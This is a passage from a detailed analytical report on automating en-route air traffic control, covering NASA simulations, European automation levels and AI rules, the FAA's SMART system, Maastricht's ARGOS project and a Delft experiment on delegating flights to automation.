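The American government office planning the next generation of air traffic control had suggested reserving some airspace for equipped aircraft. Such airspace is easier to manage because all the aircraft in it work in the same way, and it gives airlines a reason to buy the equipment. However, the space goes unused when few equipped aircraft want it, and other aircraft lose possible routes, which hurts most when storms have already closed some.

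Kopardekar and colleagues concluded that strict, fixed separation of equipped and unequipped aircraft was unnecessary and might waste capacity. They proposed admitting unequipped aircraft as long as three quantities stayed below a threshold: the number already in the sector, the overall traffic density, and the number of aircraft off their planned paths or soon to leave them. A sector could then be open to all aircraft in the early morning and nearly closed to unequipped ones at noon.

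Judging by their own figures, there will be less room for other aircraft as more airlines install datalink, so busy sectors would end up nearly reserved for equipped aircraft anyway. For an operator of older aircraft, a refusal that depends on current traffic may even be harder to plan around than a fixed boundary. Still, the flexible rule is better for everyone while equipped traffic is light. With 15 equipped aircraft in the sector, controllers thought they could keep almost all of the unequipped ones.

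The 2012 experiment was less encouraging for mixed traffic. Before the fully automated stage, the same controllers worked through three stages in which none, a quarter and then half of the aircraft had datalink. Traffic grew from the usual level to 1.2 and then 1.5 times that level. *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools into NextGen Air Traffic* (Gomez, Martin and colleagues, 2013) reports that the half-equipped stage went worst, with 15 of the experiment's 25 losses of separation that were not caused by simulation faults. Controllers rated its acceptability at 6.75 out of 10, compared with 8.75 for the stage closest to current practice and 9 for full automation. Most of the conflicts were between an equipped and an unequipped aircraft.

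In the half-equipped stage, however, the software only suggested solutions and the controller remained responsible for every aircraft, with or without datalink, so selected flights were not handed to automation. Controllers asked the Auto-Resolver for help with 22 percent of the conflicts and rejected 54 percent of its proposals. For short-term conflicts, they ranked fully automatic TSAFE as most useful, no tool second, and TSAFE that only made suggestions last. The result fits de Rooij's objection to shared authority over the same aircraft better than it fits an objection to mixed traffic. But traffic, tools and equipage all changed together from stage to stage, always in the same order, so the experiment cannot isolate one cause.

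Kopardekar and colleagues review some older experiments that varied who was responsible for separating aircraft whose pilots were free to choose their own paths. When controllers were responsible, their workload was highest with the largest number of these aircraft, because they kept trying to work out what the pilots intended. In another experiment the pilots were responsible, and the number of such aircraft made little or no difference to the controllers, even when it rose from 8 to 28 in a sector. Those aircraft kept themselves apart without a ground computer, but if the result carries over to ground automation, a controller gains most from delegation when someone else is responsible for the delegated flights. The fully automated stage in 2012 relieved controllers of some of this responsibility. Mercer and colleagues explain that controllers would not be accountable for a loss of separation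 if the automation had never detected the conflict, never alerted them or never issued a TSAFE turn.

### An easy condition to check, and a poor guide to difficulty

Equipage is a convenient basis for choosing which flights to automate. The flight plan lists what an aircraft carries, so software can sort flights before they reach the sector without having to predict anything. A flight rarely changes groups on the way unless a connection drops. Controllers can tell the two groups apart at a glance if the screen shows them differently, as NASA's did.

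But datalink only determines whether the automation can send an aircraft a clearance. It doesn't affect whether the aircraft will need one or how well a computer can predict its path. In the example sector, a rule based on equipage leaves the controller with aircraft E, which is level and has no conflict, and gives the automation aircraft C, the hardest of the five.

The 2010 simulation suggests that this is a bad trade. Every aircraft in it had datalink, and the automation still had its worst difficulties with those climbing or descending. In the mixed-equipage experiment, the proportion of unequipped aircraft that were climbing or descending was one of the factors that best explained the controllers' workload. The controller's share of the traffic also depends on which airlines have upgraded their fleets, so it may be a few quiet overflights one hour and a stream of descending aircraft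 the next. Datalink therefore works as a minimum requirement, but a centre that wants to give the automation the easier flights also needs a criterion based on what each flight is going to do.

The simulations also simplified datalink communication. In 2010, a clearance from the Auto-Resolver loaded automatically into the aircraft's flight management system, and the aircraft flew it. On a real flight, the pilots first decide whether they can comply, and a CPDLC reply can take longer than the two minutes that TSAFE leaves. The concept therefore called for a separate, high-priority link for TSAFE's turns, as Prevot and colleagues note.

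The simulations also left out other difficulties of a real control room. The researchers did not make the automation fail on purpose in any of these runs, and they left emergencies and other abnormal situations to separate studies. In 2012 they did not systematically include pilots' requests to change level because of turbulence, although a busy sector may get many of these at once. Retired controllers managed the surrounding airspace, so the experiments provide little evidence about the boundary between an automated sector and an ordinary one with its own traffic problems.

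No one ran the same traffic under both arrangements, either. The busiest sector in the mixed-equipage experiment reached 64 aircraft, and the busiest in the 2010 simulation reached 62. But the controllers were doing different work. In the mixed-equipage experiment, the controller was talking to unequipped aircraft and resolving mixed conflicts, while in the 2010 simulation, the controller was routing traffic around storms and adjusting arrival times. Comparing the two totals therefore can't establish which arrangement left more spare capacity.

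## Europe's automation levels and the predefined scope

NASA's researchers wrote the limits of their automation into the software for each experiment, while European planners have tried to describe such limits in general terms for control centres across the continent. The *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), from the EU research partnership SESAR Joint Undertaking, sets out how air traffic management (ATM) should develop until 2045 and grades automation from level 0 to level 4.

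The automation levels differ mainly in who chooses a solution and who carries it out. The table applies them to the conflict in the example sector between A, which is flying level at 35,000 feet, and C, which is climbing through that altitude.

| Level | Name | Conflict between A and C | Human's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low automation | Software displays the conflict. The controller finds a solution and gives the clearance. | full |
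| 1 | Decision support | Software shows several levels at which C could stop. The controller picks one and gives the clearance. | full |
| 2 | Resolution support | Software proposes stopping C at 34,000 feet and sends the clearance once the controller agrees. | full |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Software stops C at 34,000 feet. The controller watches and can overrule it. | partial |
| 4 | Confined automation | Software stops C without involving the controller, provided that such conflicts are within its scope. | limited |

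The 2020 edition called level 4 "high automation" and had a level 5, full automation, above it. In 2025 the planners renamed level 4 and dropped level 5, so even the highest level now has a limited scope, and a person is responsible for anything outside it. Their vision for 2045 still includes fully automated control in certain phases of flight, even in "non-nominal" (abnormal) situations, but elsewhere they rely on people to act flexibly in those situations. It is therefore unclear whether an engine failure, for example, would fall within the scope.

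### Who decides what the automation handles

At level 3 the controller is a "supervisor" who decides which tasks or situations to leave to the automation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking gives the example of a controller choosing which aircraft the automation should guide. The controller thus hands over only selected flights, much as in the explicit mode of the French SAINTEX experiments. The controller may overrule the automation because of information it lacks, such as a pilot's remark over the radio about turbulence ahead.

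At level 4 the controller becomes a "safeguarder", and the automation makes every decision and carries it out "silently" within the predefined scope. Designers set this scope in advance, so nobody has to pick flights one at a time. They could define it as all traffic in a quiet sector at night, or as level overflights in a busy sector by day. Level 4 therefore allows handover of either a whole sector or selected traffic. Level 3 does too, since a supervisor could delegate every flight.

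Automation that doesn't report routine clearances spares the controller a stream of messages. But a controller who has to step in may then know little about what the automation has been doing, and may not be able to respond in time. The planners also expect controllers to cover wider areas than today, with qualifications tied to the system instead of to particular sectors. A safeguarder might then have to step in without knowing the local traffic patterns as well as today's controllers do.

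### One flight, two return rules

Under the definition of level 4, automation that is outside its scope requests supervision from the human operator, and any human intervention returns it to level 3. In the description of the safeguarder's role, by contrast, a system at risk of leaving its design limits "suggests moving back to level 3 or lower".

Flight B, for example, is cruising north at 39,000 feet under level 4 automation. One of the scope conditions is that no other aircraft will come within 10 miles of it at the same altitude. At 12:00 the human controller turns C away from A and clears it to climb to 39,000 feet. The software now predicts that C will pass 8 miles from B at 12:09. That is more than the separation minimum of 5 miles, so there is no conflict, but B no longer meets the condition.

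Under the request rule, the automation requests supervision at 12:00. The controller looks at the two aircraft, decides that 8 miles is enough and does not intervene. C passes, and B meets the condition again. Because the controller did not intervene, the automation does not return to level 3, even though a human supervises B for the several minutes it is outside the scope.

Suppose instead that the controller turns B by 10 degrees to be safe. This is an intervention, so the automation goes back to level 3. But the automation can still guide B, and may even choose when to turn it back to its route. Under this rule, the controller must supervise the flight, and taking it over completely would be a further step.

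Under the suggestion rule, the warning could come while B still meets the condition. If the software predicted that C would pass 12 miles away, with a possible error of 3 miles, B would be at risk of leaving the scope and the system would suggest a lower level. At level 3 the automation would keep handling B under supervision, at level 2 it would propose a turn and wait for approval, and at level 0 the controller would decide what to do without its help. The controller could presumably decline the suggestion. If the prediction then worsened to 8 miles, B would be outside the scope with the automation still at level 4, which a confined system is supposed to prevent.

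Neither rule covers a controller who is too busy with A and C to answer. The automation might carry on as before, put B into a safe holding arrangement, or alert a colleague. Carrying on would be harmless in this example, but not if B had left the scope because of a conflict the software could not solve.

The suggestion rule has one clear advantage in the words "or lower". If B's datalink fails, going back to level 3 doesn't help, because level 3 automation also has to send clearances by datalink, so someone must speak to the pilots. Level 3 also may not help when a situation has become too complex for the automation, because the software still chooses the solution and the supervisor has to judge whether it is good.

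The plan also blurs the difference between the two levels. Its definitions use "supervision" only for level 3 and "safeguarding" for level 4, but in the role description the level 4 system works "under the supervision of the human". If the controller is already supervising at level 4, a request for supervision adds little.

### What a centre would still have to decide

The SESAR Joint Undertaking sets the scope with a general test, whether a task or situation has become too complex for the automation, rather than a list of conditions. A computer can't apply that test without a definition of complexity. SAINTEX and NASA's Auto-Resolver had much more precise tests, such as level flight or a maximum angle of turn. A continental plan probably shouldn't fix such thresholds, since one that suits the Atlantic may be useless over Belgium. But until someone chooses them, two centres could both claim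 level 4 while automating very different shares of their traffic.

The warning time is also undefined, and it depends heavily on how designers write the conditions. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at 15 miles a minute, so if the 10-mile condition applied to their actual distance instead of their predicted distance, they would go from 10 miles apart to 5 in 20 seconds. A condition based on predictions could give several minutes' notice of the same encounter. Some failures, such as a lost datalink connection, may come with no notice, so a centre can't promise its controllers a minimum warning time for every return.

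It is also unclear how many flights a change of automation level covers. If the automation is guiding B and twenty other quiet flights, the controller's turn could put B alone at level 3, or all twenty-one. The second reading would leave the controller supervising twenty flights that have nothing to do with the problem. The rule refers to the automation as a whole, which suggests the second reading, but the level 3 example of choosing individual aircraft suggests the first. NASA's own simulations used a smaller unit than the sector, giving the controller a single conflict and leaving the others to the automation.

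This choice matters because controllers may intervene often. In NASA's 2012 simulation, they blocked the automation about once every twelve minutes in each sector. If each block had returned a whole sector to level 3, controllers could have spent much of their time as supervisors, depending on how quickly the automation could return to level 4. The plan has no rule for that return either. It could happen automatically once every condition holds again, or only when the controller agrees. An automatic return saves work, but a flight near a threshold might switch back and forth, and the controller would have to keep track of who was guiding it.

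"Any human intervention" also includes interventions unrelated to safety. A controller who gives flight B a more direct route as a favour to the airline would return the automation to level 3, even if B met every condition throughout. This makes it clear that a person has become involved, but it may also discourage useful shortcuts, because the controller would have to supervise afterwards.

### Level 0 in 2030, level 4 in 2045

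In 2025, European controllers still gave most clearances by voice and had limited help from tools that detect and resolve conflicts. Unlike in NASA's 2010 simulation, a CPDLC clearance could not go directly into the aircraft's systems. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects Europe to remain at level 0 in 2030, but with more machine learning in supporting tasks and significant progress in developing platforms for level 2 and above.

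The planners want to reach level 2 by 2035, with speech recognition, displays that direct the controller's attention, and better prediction of flight paths. They also want one planning controller to support two executive controllers in some sectors. By 2045, they want certain phases of flight to be at level 4, with lower levels available whenever a situation falls outside the predefined scope.

The milestones include no year for level 3, although level 4 automation would fall back to that level. The level 4 milestone comes ten years after the level 2 milestone. In that time, controllers would have to learn to supervise automation that chooses and carries out its own solutions, and then to leave it unsupervised most of the time.

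Europe's strategy up to 2035 is largely function-based. De Rooij urges researchers and control centres to look beyond it and let a limited group of flights reach a high level of automation sooner. Maastricht's ARGOS project, which has its own automation levels, takes this approach.

### European rules for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI on a separate scale. When automation uses AI, the SESAR Joint Undertaking matches its own levels 0 to 4 with EASA's levels 1A, 1B, 2A, 2B and 3A, in that order.

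EASA and the Master Plan number their automation levels differently. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) describes its level 2 as cooperation or collaboration, with the AI deciding or acting under human oversight. This covers levels 2 and 3 of the Master Plan. EASA's level 3, "advanced automation", involves limited or no human intervention in real time and corresponds to the Master Plan's level 4. EASA also has a level 0, for AI that processes information without dealing directly with a user or influencing decisions. Software that prepares information for a controller is level 0 in the Master Plan but level 1 for EASA.

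Automation can reach level 4 without AI. The SESAR planners expect conventional software to be enough for high levels of automation in simple tasks, and AI to be necessary for more complex ones. A centre that automated only widely spaced overflights at a constant altitude might therefore avoid the AI rules, though it would still need approval under the ordinary rules for air traffic control systems. This depends on how AI is defined, since EASA also uses the term for systems based on logic or expert knowledge.

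As of September 2026, the specific European rules on AI in aviation were still proposals. EASA published guidance on its levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 and proposed a new edition on 3 June 2026. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September paper lists the first proposal among its recent work but doesn't mention a second. EASA's outline of the project lists the regulations on air traffic services and controller licences among those affected.

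EASA nevertheless suggests that authorities ask applicants about much of what the Master Plan leaves open, including the boundaries of the system's intended use, what the system should not do, and whether the tests cover abnormal and borderline situations. It also suggests asking whether the human's expected role is realistic, since placing a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself. A centre seeking approval for level 4 would have trouble answering these questions without clearly defined scope conditions and a clearly defined procedure for returning control.

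### Responsibility for an automated clearance

Suppose level 4 automation clears an aircraft to descend, and the aircraft then passes 4 miles from another at the same altitude. The automation did not prompt the controller to supervise, so the controller had no reason to look. European planners and regulators have not settled who would be legally responsible.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects humans and automation to "share responsibility for ensuring safety and efficiency". This may describe how they divide the work, but it can't settle who is liable, because software cannot lose a licence or pay damages. In its September paper, EASA lists questions for authorities to ask, including who "remains responsible" for a decision under advanced automation, but it doesn't answer that question.

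Researchers have made opposite assumptions about the controller's responsibility. The controller would be responsible for B under de Rooij's arrangement, but not under NASA's 2012 rules if the automation had given no alert. The NASA rule fits level 4 better, because a controller with final responsibility would feel obliged to check every silent clearance, which is level 3 work. But if the controller is excused, someone else must be responsible, most obviously the manufacturer or the organisation that runs the centre. Without a specific rule, a court would have to apply general law on negligence and defective equipment, and the results might differ between countries.

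### The American position

The FAA has been more definite about who separates aircraft, although it is using AI widely for planning. According to its *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract on 22 June 2026 for software that includes a system called SMART. SMART predicts congestion from airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, and recommends routes and departure times before aircraft take off. The "conflicts" that the FAA says SMART identifies are clashes between planned traffic and available capacity, not two aircraft about to pass too close together.

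The FAA began using SMART over Washington, DC, on 21 September. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 12 November that it covered all 22 en-route centres. By then it had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes each, according to *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (Slashdot, 2026). FAA specialists check the recommendations before passing them on, and local controllers can reject them.

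The FAA states in its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, that controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated". In its September announcement, quoted by Slashdot, the agency adds that SMART cannot replace controllers' critical role or take over control of an aircraft. These statements are about SMART, so they do not rule out a different system that would separate aircraft.

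Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has gone further. When asked whether he would replace a controller and let AI manage the airspace, he answered "hell no", according to CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. This is a political commitment that a successor could reverse, and it differs greatly from the FAA's old plans for AERA 3.

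## Maastricht's ARGOS: one system with both modes

EUROCONTROL's control centre in Maastricht plans to use one system to automate either selected flights or a whole sector. The system, ARGOS (ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System), is meant to control basic flights from entry to exit and help human controllers with the others. When traffic is light enough, it could control every flight in a sector.

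Maastricht is a difficult place to try this. The centre controls 262,000 square kilometres of airspace, slightly more than the area of the United Kingdom, according to EUROCONTROL's *MUAC, Maastricht*. EUROCONTROL (2026) counted 1,829,242 flights there in 2025, or about 5,000 a day, with a record of 5,831 on 4 July. Santurbano (2023), then the centre's director, explained in *Bridging Research and Operations* that about 80 percent of the traffic climbs or descends because Amsterdam, Frankfurt, London, Paris and other major airports lie below or next to the airspace.

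If only level overflights counted as basic, ARGOS could take about a fifth of the flights. The share in any one sector is probably higher, since an aircraft that climbs in one sector may cross the next at a constant level. A climbing aircraft with nothing near its path may also need little attention. How much work ARGOS could take over therefore depends heavily on how the centre defines a basic flight.

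### From night traffic to basic flights

The project began with the idea of a system that could control traffic between one and three in the morning, according to EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019). The planners then moved on to basic traffic in general, and to helping controllers with complex traffic. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* still gives night traffic as its example of when the system might act alone.

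An internal study in 2017 found that the centre was developing its tools product by product, without a systematic approach to automation. The planners doubted the common assumption that automating one task after another would eventually lead to full automation, because the difficulties grew as they automated further. They expected this gradual approach to pass through a stage in which software makes most of the decisions and people only monitor it. To avoid that stage, they chose a constraint-based strategy, which starts with full automation in a limited environment.

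The planners also wanted to begin with the easy traffic, to take people out of situations where they perform poorly because they have too little to do. Hendrickx recalls in the 2023 slides *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* that the centre's controllers found the work boring during the pandemic, when they had too little to do, and that the centre used high-intensity training to maintain their competence.

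### How ARGOS plans a flight

Hendrickx, who heads air traffic management development at the centre, lists what ARGOS has to do. It should send each aircraft directly to its exit point and keep it inside the sector. Aircraft that have to climb should reach their exit level as soon as possible, and those that have to descend should start as late as possible. ARGOS should also put aircraft in order at the exit and produce stable solutions, presumably so that a plan doesn't change whenever the traffic shifts slightly.

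Above all, ARGOS's plan must be free of conflicts. The required spacing between two aircraft grows with the time ahead, from 5 nautical miles now to 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. In 2019, the requirements for one and eight minutes ahead were 5.5 and 6.5 miles.

Suppose aircraft A and another flight at the same level are predicted to pass 7 miles apart in eight minutes. The 2019 rule would accept this, but the 2023 rule requires a new plan, even though 7 miles would be enough if the prediction were the same one minute before they passed. The larger margin makes ARGOS intervene more often but makes prediction errors less dangerous.

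Such errors are most likely with climbing and descending aircraft, which caused most of the trouble in NASA's 2010 simulation. Maastricht wants to reduce them with a machine-learning model that would estimate an aircraft's speed and climb rate from factors such as its type, its operator, its departure and destination airports, and the temperature.

The planners also wanted controllers to be able to question the software. An early version of ARGOS had to answer eight questions, such as why an aircraft was flying a heading instead of going directly to its exit, why it had not started climbing, what climb rate the plan assumed, and when ARGOS would transfer it to the next sector. An "answers window" was to show the replies.

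### The three modes

De Rooij describes three modes of operation, which a controller could select.

In mode 1, ARGOS suggests a plan for every flight. For C, which is climbing through A's level in the example sector, the plan might be to level off at 34,000 feet until A has passed and then climb to 37,000. The controller approves the plan, rejects it or asks for a revision. If C has CPDLC, ARGOS carries out the approved plan. Otherwise, ARGOS reminds the controller to act and preselects the clearance in the menu, but the controller has to give it to the pilots by voice.

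In mode 2, an algorithm assigns certain flights to ARGOS, which plans their paths and sends their clearances. The controller handles all the other flights and can take back any flight from ARGOS. This is selected-traffic handover. If the algorithm picks only basic flights, ARGOS gets B and the controller keeps A and C.

In mode 3, ARGOS controls all the flights and alerts the controller to any that are outside its "comfort zone". The controller can then either monitor the flight while ARGOS continues to control it, which keeps the system in mode 3, or take the flight back, which drops the system to mode 2. The European Master Plan uses different numbering, and its closest match for mode 3 is level 4.

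The comfort zone is ARGOS's version of a predefined scope, but de Rooij's table of the modes doesn't list conditions for it. The zone would have to be wider than the definition of a basic flight. If the two were the same, ARGOS would raise an alert for A and C as soon as they entered the sector, and mode 3 would rarely last long by day. So ARGOS has to be able to resolve harder conflicts in mode 3 than in mode 2, even though the controller is less involved in mode 3. This matters less at night because most flights have little traffic around them.

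The definition of a basic flight was also unfinished. In 2019 the centre was training a machine-learning model to recognise such flights and had its first results. Four years later, Hendrickx still listed the classification among the advanced requirements, not the initial ones. A learned model may match controllers' judgment better than a few fixed thresholds, but controllers would probably find it harder to predict which flights it will classify as basic.

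### One sector moves from mode 3 to mode 2

When a controller takes back a single flight, whole-sector handover becomes selected-traffic handover. Each further flight the controller takes leaves ARGOS with one fewer. The table shows the example sector on a quiet night, this time with datalink on all five aircraft, including E.

| Time | Event | Mode | ARGOS controls | Human controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
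| 02:00 | ARGOS plans to stop C at 34,000 feet, below A. | 3 | A, B, C, D, E | none |
| 02:03 | D's pilots ask to fly around a storm. The controller takes D. | 2 | A, B, C, E | D |
| 02:05 | D's new path will cross E's. The controller takes E. | 2 | A, B, C | D, E |
| 02:06 | C is in the way of the solution for D. The controller takes C and A. | 2 | B | A, C, D, E |

At 02:03 ARGOS alerts the controller because, in this example, its designers have left detours around storms outside the comfort zone. The controller could monitor D and leave the system in mode 3, but decides to guide D personally. D is descending, and its new path would bring it close to E, which is level at 32,000 feet. This is a mixed conflict, so the controller takes E as well to keep ARGOS from moving it at the same moment.

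The simplest solution is to hold D at 33,000 feet until it has passed E. But C is nearby and about to climb through that level to 34,000. The controller takes over C to stop its climb below that level, and then takes over A, because C and A should not be split between the controller and ARGOS. Three minutes after the controller first got control back, ARGOS is handling only B.

The mode changed only once in those three minutes, while the controller went from handling no flights to handling four out of five. "Mode 2" can therefore describe a sector where ARGOS controls nearly all the flights or almost none. To know whether a controller is coping, a supervisor would have to look at the number and type of flights as well as the mode.

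This example assumes that a flight changes hands only when the controller takes it. But mode 2 has an allocation algorithm, and de Rooij's table doesn't specify whether it would sort the traffic again after the first return. If it did so at 02:03, it might give the controller A and C as well as D, the only flight the controller asked for, because neither A nor C is a basic flight. If the algorithm waited, the controller would start with less work but might have to take over the others later, at a worse moment.

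The table also gives no rule for returning to mode 3. Once D has left the sector, someone presumably has to hand the remaining flights back to ARGOS and select the mode again. Still, the rule for dropping out of mode 3 is clearer than the Master Plan's, which does not specify whether an intervention affects one flight or all of them. In ARGOS, the controller can take one flight and leave the rest with the automation.

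Mode 3 relies on ARGOS to recognise when a flight has left its comfort zone. According to de Rooij, the project also envisages an independent system that would monitor ARGOS and could raise the alarm if ARGOS did not.

### What the aircraft have to carry

Maastricht has used datalink operationally since 2001, when it became the first centre in the world to do so over a continent. Some aircraft are still exempt from the European CPDLC requirement. In mode 1, ARGOS can still help with an aircraft that lacks datalink, because the controller gives the clearances by voice. In mode 2, the algorithm can leave that aircraft to the controller.

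Mode 3 has no such easy solution, since ARGOS is supposed to carry out the plans for all flights. A person would have to control any aircraft without CPDLC, so a single one would in effect put the sector in mode 2 from the start. Even if only one flight in twenty lacked the link, a sector with ten aircraft would contain at least one such flight about 40 percent of the time.

A second type of datalink, ADS-C (automatic dependent surveillance – contract), lets an aircraft transmit to the ground the path that its flight management system has calculated, including the predicted points where it will finish climbing and start descending. Maastricht began testing this in 2020 and made it fully operational in 2022. According to ATC Network's *MUAC starts operational use of ATN Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Contract (ADS-C)*, an aircraft needs both ADS-C and a newer version of CPDLC, and its operator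 has to register it on a list for each.

De Rooij reports that in 2024 about 130 of the centre's 5,500 daily flights, or 2.4 percent, established an ADS-C connection. The centre forecast 800 a day for 2026, which would be about one flight in seven at summer 2025 traffic levels. That increase would come ahead of a European requirement for newly built aircraft from 2028, but older aircraft will remain in service long after that.

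The downlinked path shows the centre how soon C is expected to reach 34,000 feet, so the centre doesn't have to estimate the climb from the ground. ARGOS could also use the path to check that an aircraft is following its clearance. Hendrickx describes two main checks. After a level change, the ground system checks the altitude the pilots have selected, which the aircraft's transponder transmits. After a route change, it checks the path received through ADS-C.

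ARGOS could therefore confirm a new level for many more aircraft than it could a new route. If an aircraft without ADS-C had the wrong route in its system, the software might not detect the error until the aircraft turned the wrong way. This is one reason for an early version of ARGOS to resolve conflicts by changing levels where possible, though climbs and descents are harder to predict than turns.

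### What controllers already use

Maastricht has put some elements of ARGOS into service as aids for controllers. Since 2020, the menus for entering a new level have used colour to mark the levels that other traffic occupies. A more advanced tool, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD), followed in March 2024. It shows which combinations of level and heading will keep an aircraft free of conflicts for the next eight minutes and highlights any aircraft in the way.

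For aircraft A, LORD might show that staying at 35,000 feet is safe only if the aircraft turns south, while 33,000 feet is safe on any heading. The controller then chooses between them. Before LORD, the centre's software identified possible conflicts but left controllers to work out the solutions, according to TU Delft (2024). The display grew out of the university's research into interfaces that show all the safe and unsafe options, and the idea reached Maastricht through a former student.

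The three modes were still plans in the most recent accounts of the project. In HindSight's *Focus on…MUAC Technical Systems* (2021), the head of technical systems looked forward to delegating some low-complexity situations to machines. Hendrickx showed version 2.19 of a prototype in 2023, and that September Santurbano described ARGOS as under development. A year later, TU Delft reported that its researchers were working with the centre on software that would let a controller delegate part of the traffic to a "digital colleague".

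The 2019 strategy sketched operations in December 2028, with basic and advanced traffic handled separately. In EUROCONTROL's review of 2025, published in January 2026, the centre's new director, Peggy Devestel, mentioned automation only as one of the technologies the centre wanted to explore. The centre also plans to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years, which suggests it isn't counting on ARGOS to meet its staffing needs soon.

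Getting ARGOS approved may take as long as developing the software. Under the 2019 strategy, legality, liability, oversight and certification still had to be assessed for the highest level of automation it considered. Hendrickx later expected legal claims to shift from individual operators to organisations and producers, and from negligence to defective products. At Maastricht the organisation and the producer could be the same party, because the centre develops most of its technical systems itself. EUROCONTROL would then have to answer for an ARGOS error both as the provider of air traffic control and as the maker of the software.

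### Less work, or the same work twice

Hendrickx expects ARGOS to relieve controllers of boring routine work, so they can concentrate on complex situations and handle more traffic with less stress. They would also have more time to train in the simulator, and the software might find more fuel-efficient paths than people do. De Rooij adds that the centre could use the spare capacity to run larger or busier sectors with the same number of staff.

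Handing over the basic flights may reduce a controller's work by less than it reduces the traffic. Suppose a sector has ten basic flights that each need 20 seconds of a controller's attention and ten others that each need two minutes. If ARGOS takes all the basic ones, the controller has half as many flights to handle but only a seventh less work. Most of the time that could be saved is spent on the other ten flights, where ARGOS would only give support.

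De Rooij objects to the form this support would take. Even in mode 2, Maastricht expects ARGOS to suggest plans for the flights the controller keeps. The controller then has to check each plan, so the work becomes serial again for the flights that take longest to check. If a suggestion cut the time for each non-basic flight from 120 to 90 seconds, the controller in the example would save another five minutes. If checking raised it to 150 seconds, the controller would lose five minutes, more than the 200 seconds saved on the basic flights.

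He would rather give controllers tools such as LORD, which show the possible solutions without recommending one. He also considers letting the controller decide first and having the automation check the decision, instead of the other way round. For example, if the controller were about to turn an aircraft left, the software could point out that a right turn would give the same separation with less delay, but only when the improvement was large enough to justify the interruption.

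This objection rests on research into automation in general, not on measurements of ARGOS. A controller may accept a good plan at a glance, especially if it resembles what they would have done, and the answers window could make less obvious plans quicker to check. But the 2019 strategy also promises that controllers can keep their own working styles in complex traffic. De Rooij points out that people more readily accept suggestions that match their own style, so a single planner would suit some controllers better than others.

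Maastricht wants to begin with suggestions, introducing mode 1 gradually so that controllers learn to trust the software and engineers can validate it before it acts alone. Each rejected plan would help them find a weakness at little risk. However, mode 1 applies to all flights, including basic ones, so it brings back the function-based approach that the planners had wanted to avoid. If modes 2 and 3 are approved late, controllers could spend years checking plans for flights that need hardly any attention.

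## The first Delft experiment: controllers choose which flights to delegate

In mode 2, ARGOS would need an algorithm to pick the flights it controls. The algorithm is more likely to succeed if it picks flights that controllers are willing to give up, but there was little research on which flights those are. Researchers at Delft University of Technology therefore ran a simulator experiment in which six Maastricht controllers could delegate any flight and take it back at any time. *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021) reported the first results. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* and de Rooij's thesis cover the same runs in more detail.

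### Two sectors and 104 flights

The six controllers averaged almost 15 years' experience, and four held licences for the sector group in the simulation. Each worked alone for 95 minutes, starting with five minutes that simulated taking over from a colleague. They were responsible for Delta and Jever, two sectors of similar size above the Netherlands and part of Germany. Maastricht does not combine these two in practice.

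The traffic came from an average day in February 2020, just before the pandemic. There were 21 flights in the airspace on average and 30 at the busiest moment, while a Maastricht controller would normally handle 20 to 25 in an area of that size. Of the 104 flights in total, 67 left at the level they entered at, 22 had to climb and 15 had to descend. This mix made delegation easier because nearly two-thirds of the flights needed no overall level change, whereas about 80 percent of Maastricht's traffic climbs or descends somewhere in the centre's airspace.

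As a flight approached, the colour of its label suggested who should control it, with green for the controller and blue for the automation. On Maastricht's own screens, blue marks a flight that is in the controller's area but under a different controller. Participants clicked on the call sign and could either take the flight or delegate it, regardless of the suggestion. Each participant's suggestions followed a different rule, which the researchers did not tell them.

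| Controller | Suggested for the controller | Suggested for the automation | Flight time delegated | Controller's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level change of 2,000 feet or less | larger level change | 77% | 71% |
| 2 | larger level change | level change of 2,000 feet or less | 85% | 86% |
| 3 | flights entering in Delta | flights entering in Jever | 60% | 66% |
| 4 | flights entering in Jever | flights entering in Delta | 88% | 92% |
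| 5 | all flights | none | 80% | 95% |
| 6 | none | all flights | 77% | 71% |

### Automation that could only change levels

The automation kept delegated flights separated from each other and brought them to their exit points at the right level, climbing as early and descending as late as possible. According to de Rooij, it checked every 30 seconds for conflicts in the next eight minutes. If one of the two aircraft in a conflict was climbing or descending, the automation stopped the climb or descent. If both were level, it moved one of them up or down by 1,000 feet and returned it to its level afterwards. It could not turn an aircraft or send it directly to its exit point, so a delegated flight stayed on its planned route unless the controller had already changed that route.

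The controller had to solve every mixed conflict, because the automation had no information about the controller's plans. In the example sector, a controller who delegated both A and C could have left the conflict between them to the automation, which would have stopped C's climb below A. A controller who delegated only A would have had to move C, take back control of A, or delegate C as well.

This rule avoids clashing solutions, but neither side acts if the controller fails to notice the conflict. Controllers could select two flights and ask for the predicted minimum distance between them, but otherwise their only warning was STCA, about two minutes ahead.

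### Opposite suggestions, similar choices

Most of the controllers largely ignored the suggestions. Controller 5, whose labels were all green, delegated 80 percent of flight time, and Controller 6, whose labels were all blue, delegated 77 percent. Controller 1's labels suggested keeping every flight with little or no level change, but the automation controlled those flights for 76 percent of their time.

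Only controller 3 tried to follow the suggestions, after noticing that the automation was handling all the traffic in one sector. This controller delegated 95 percent of flight time in Jever and handed over flights as they crossed the border from Delta, explaining that a single manual flight among automated ones was difficult to handle. In Delta, where the labels suggested manual control, the automation still handled 46 percent of flight time, partly because the controller did not always take back flights arriving from Jever.

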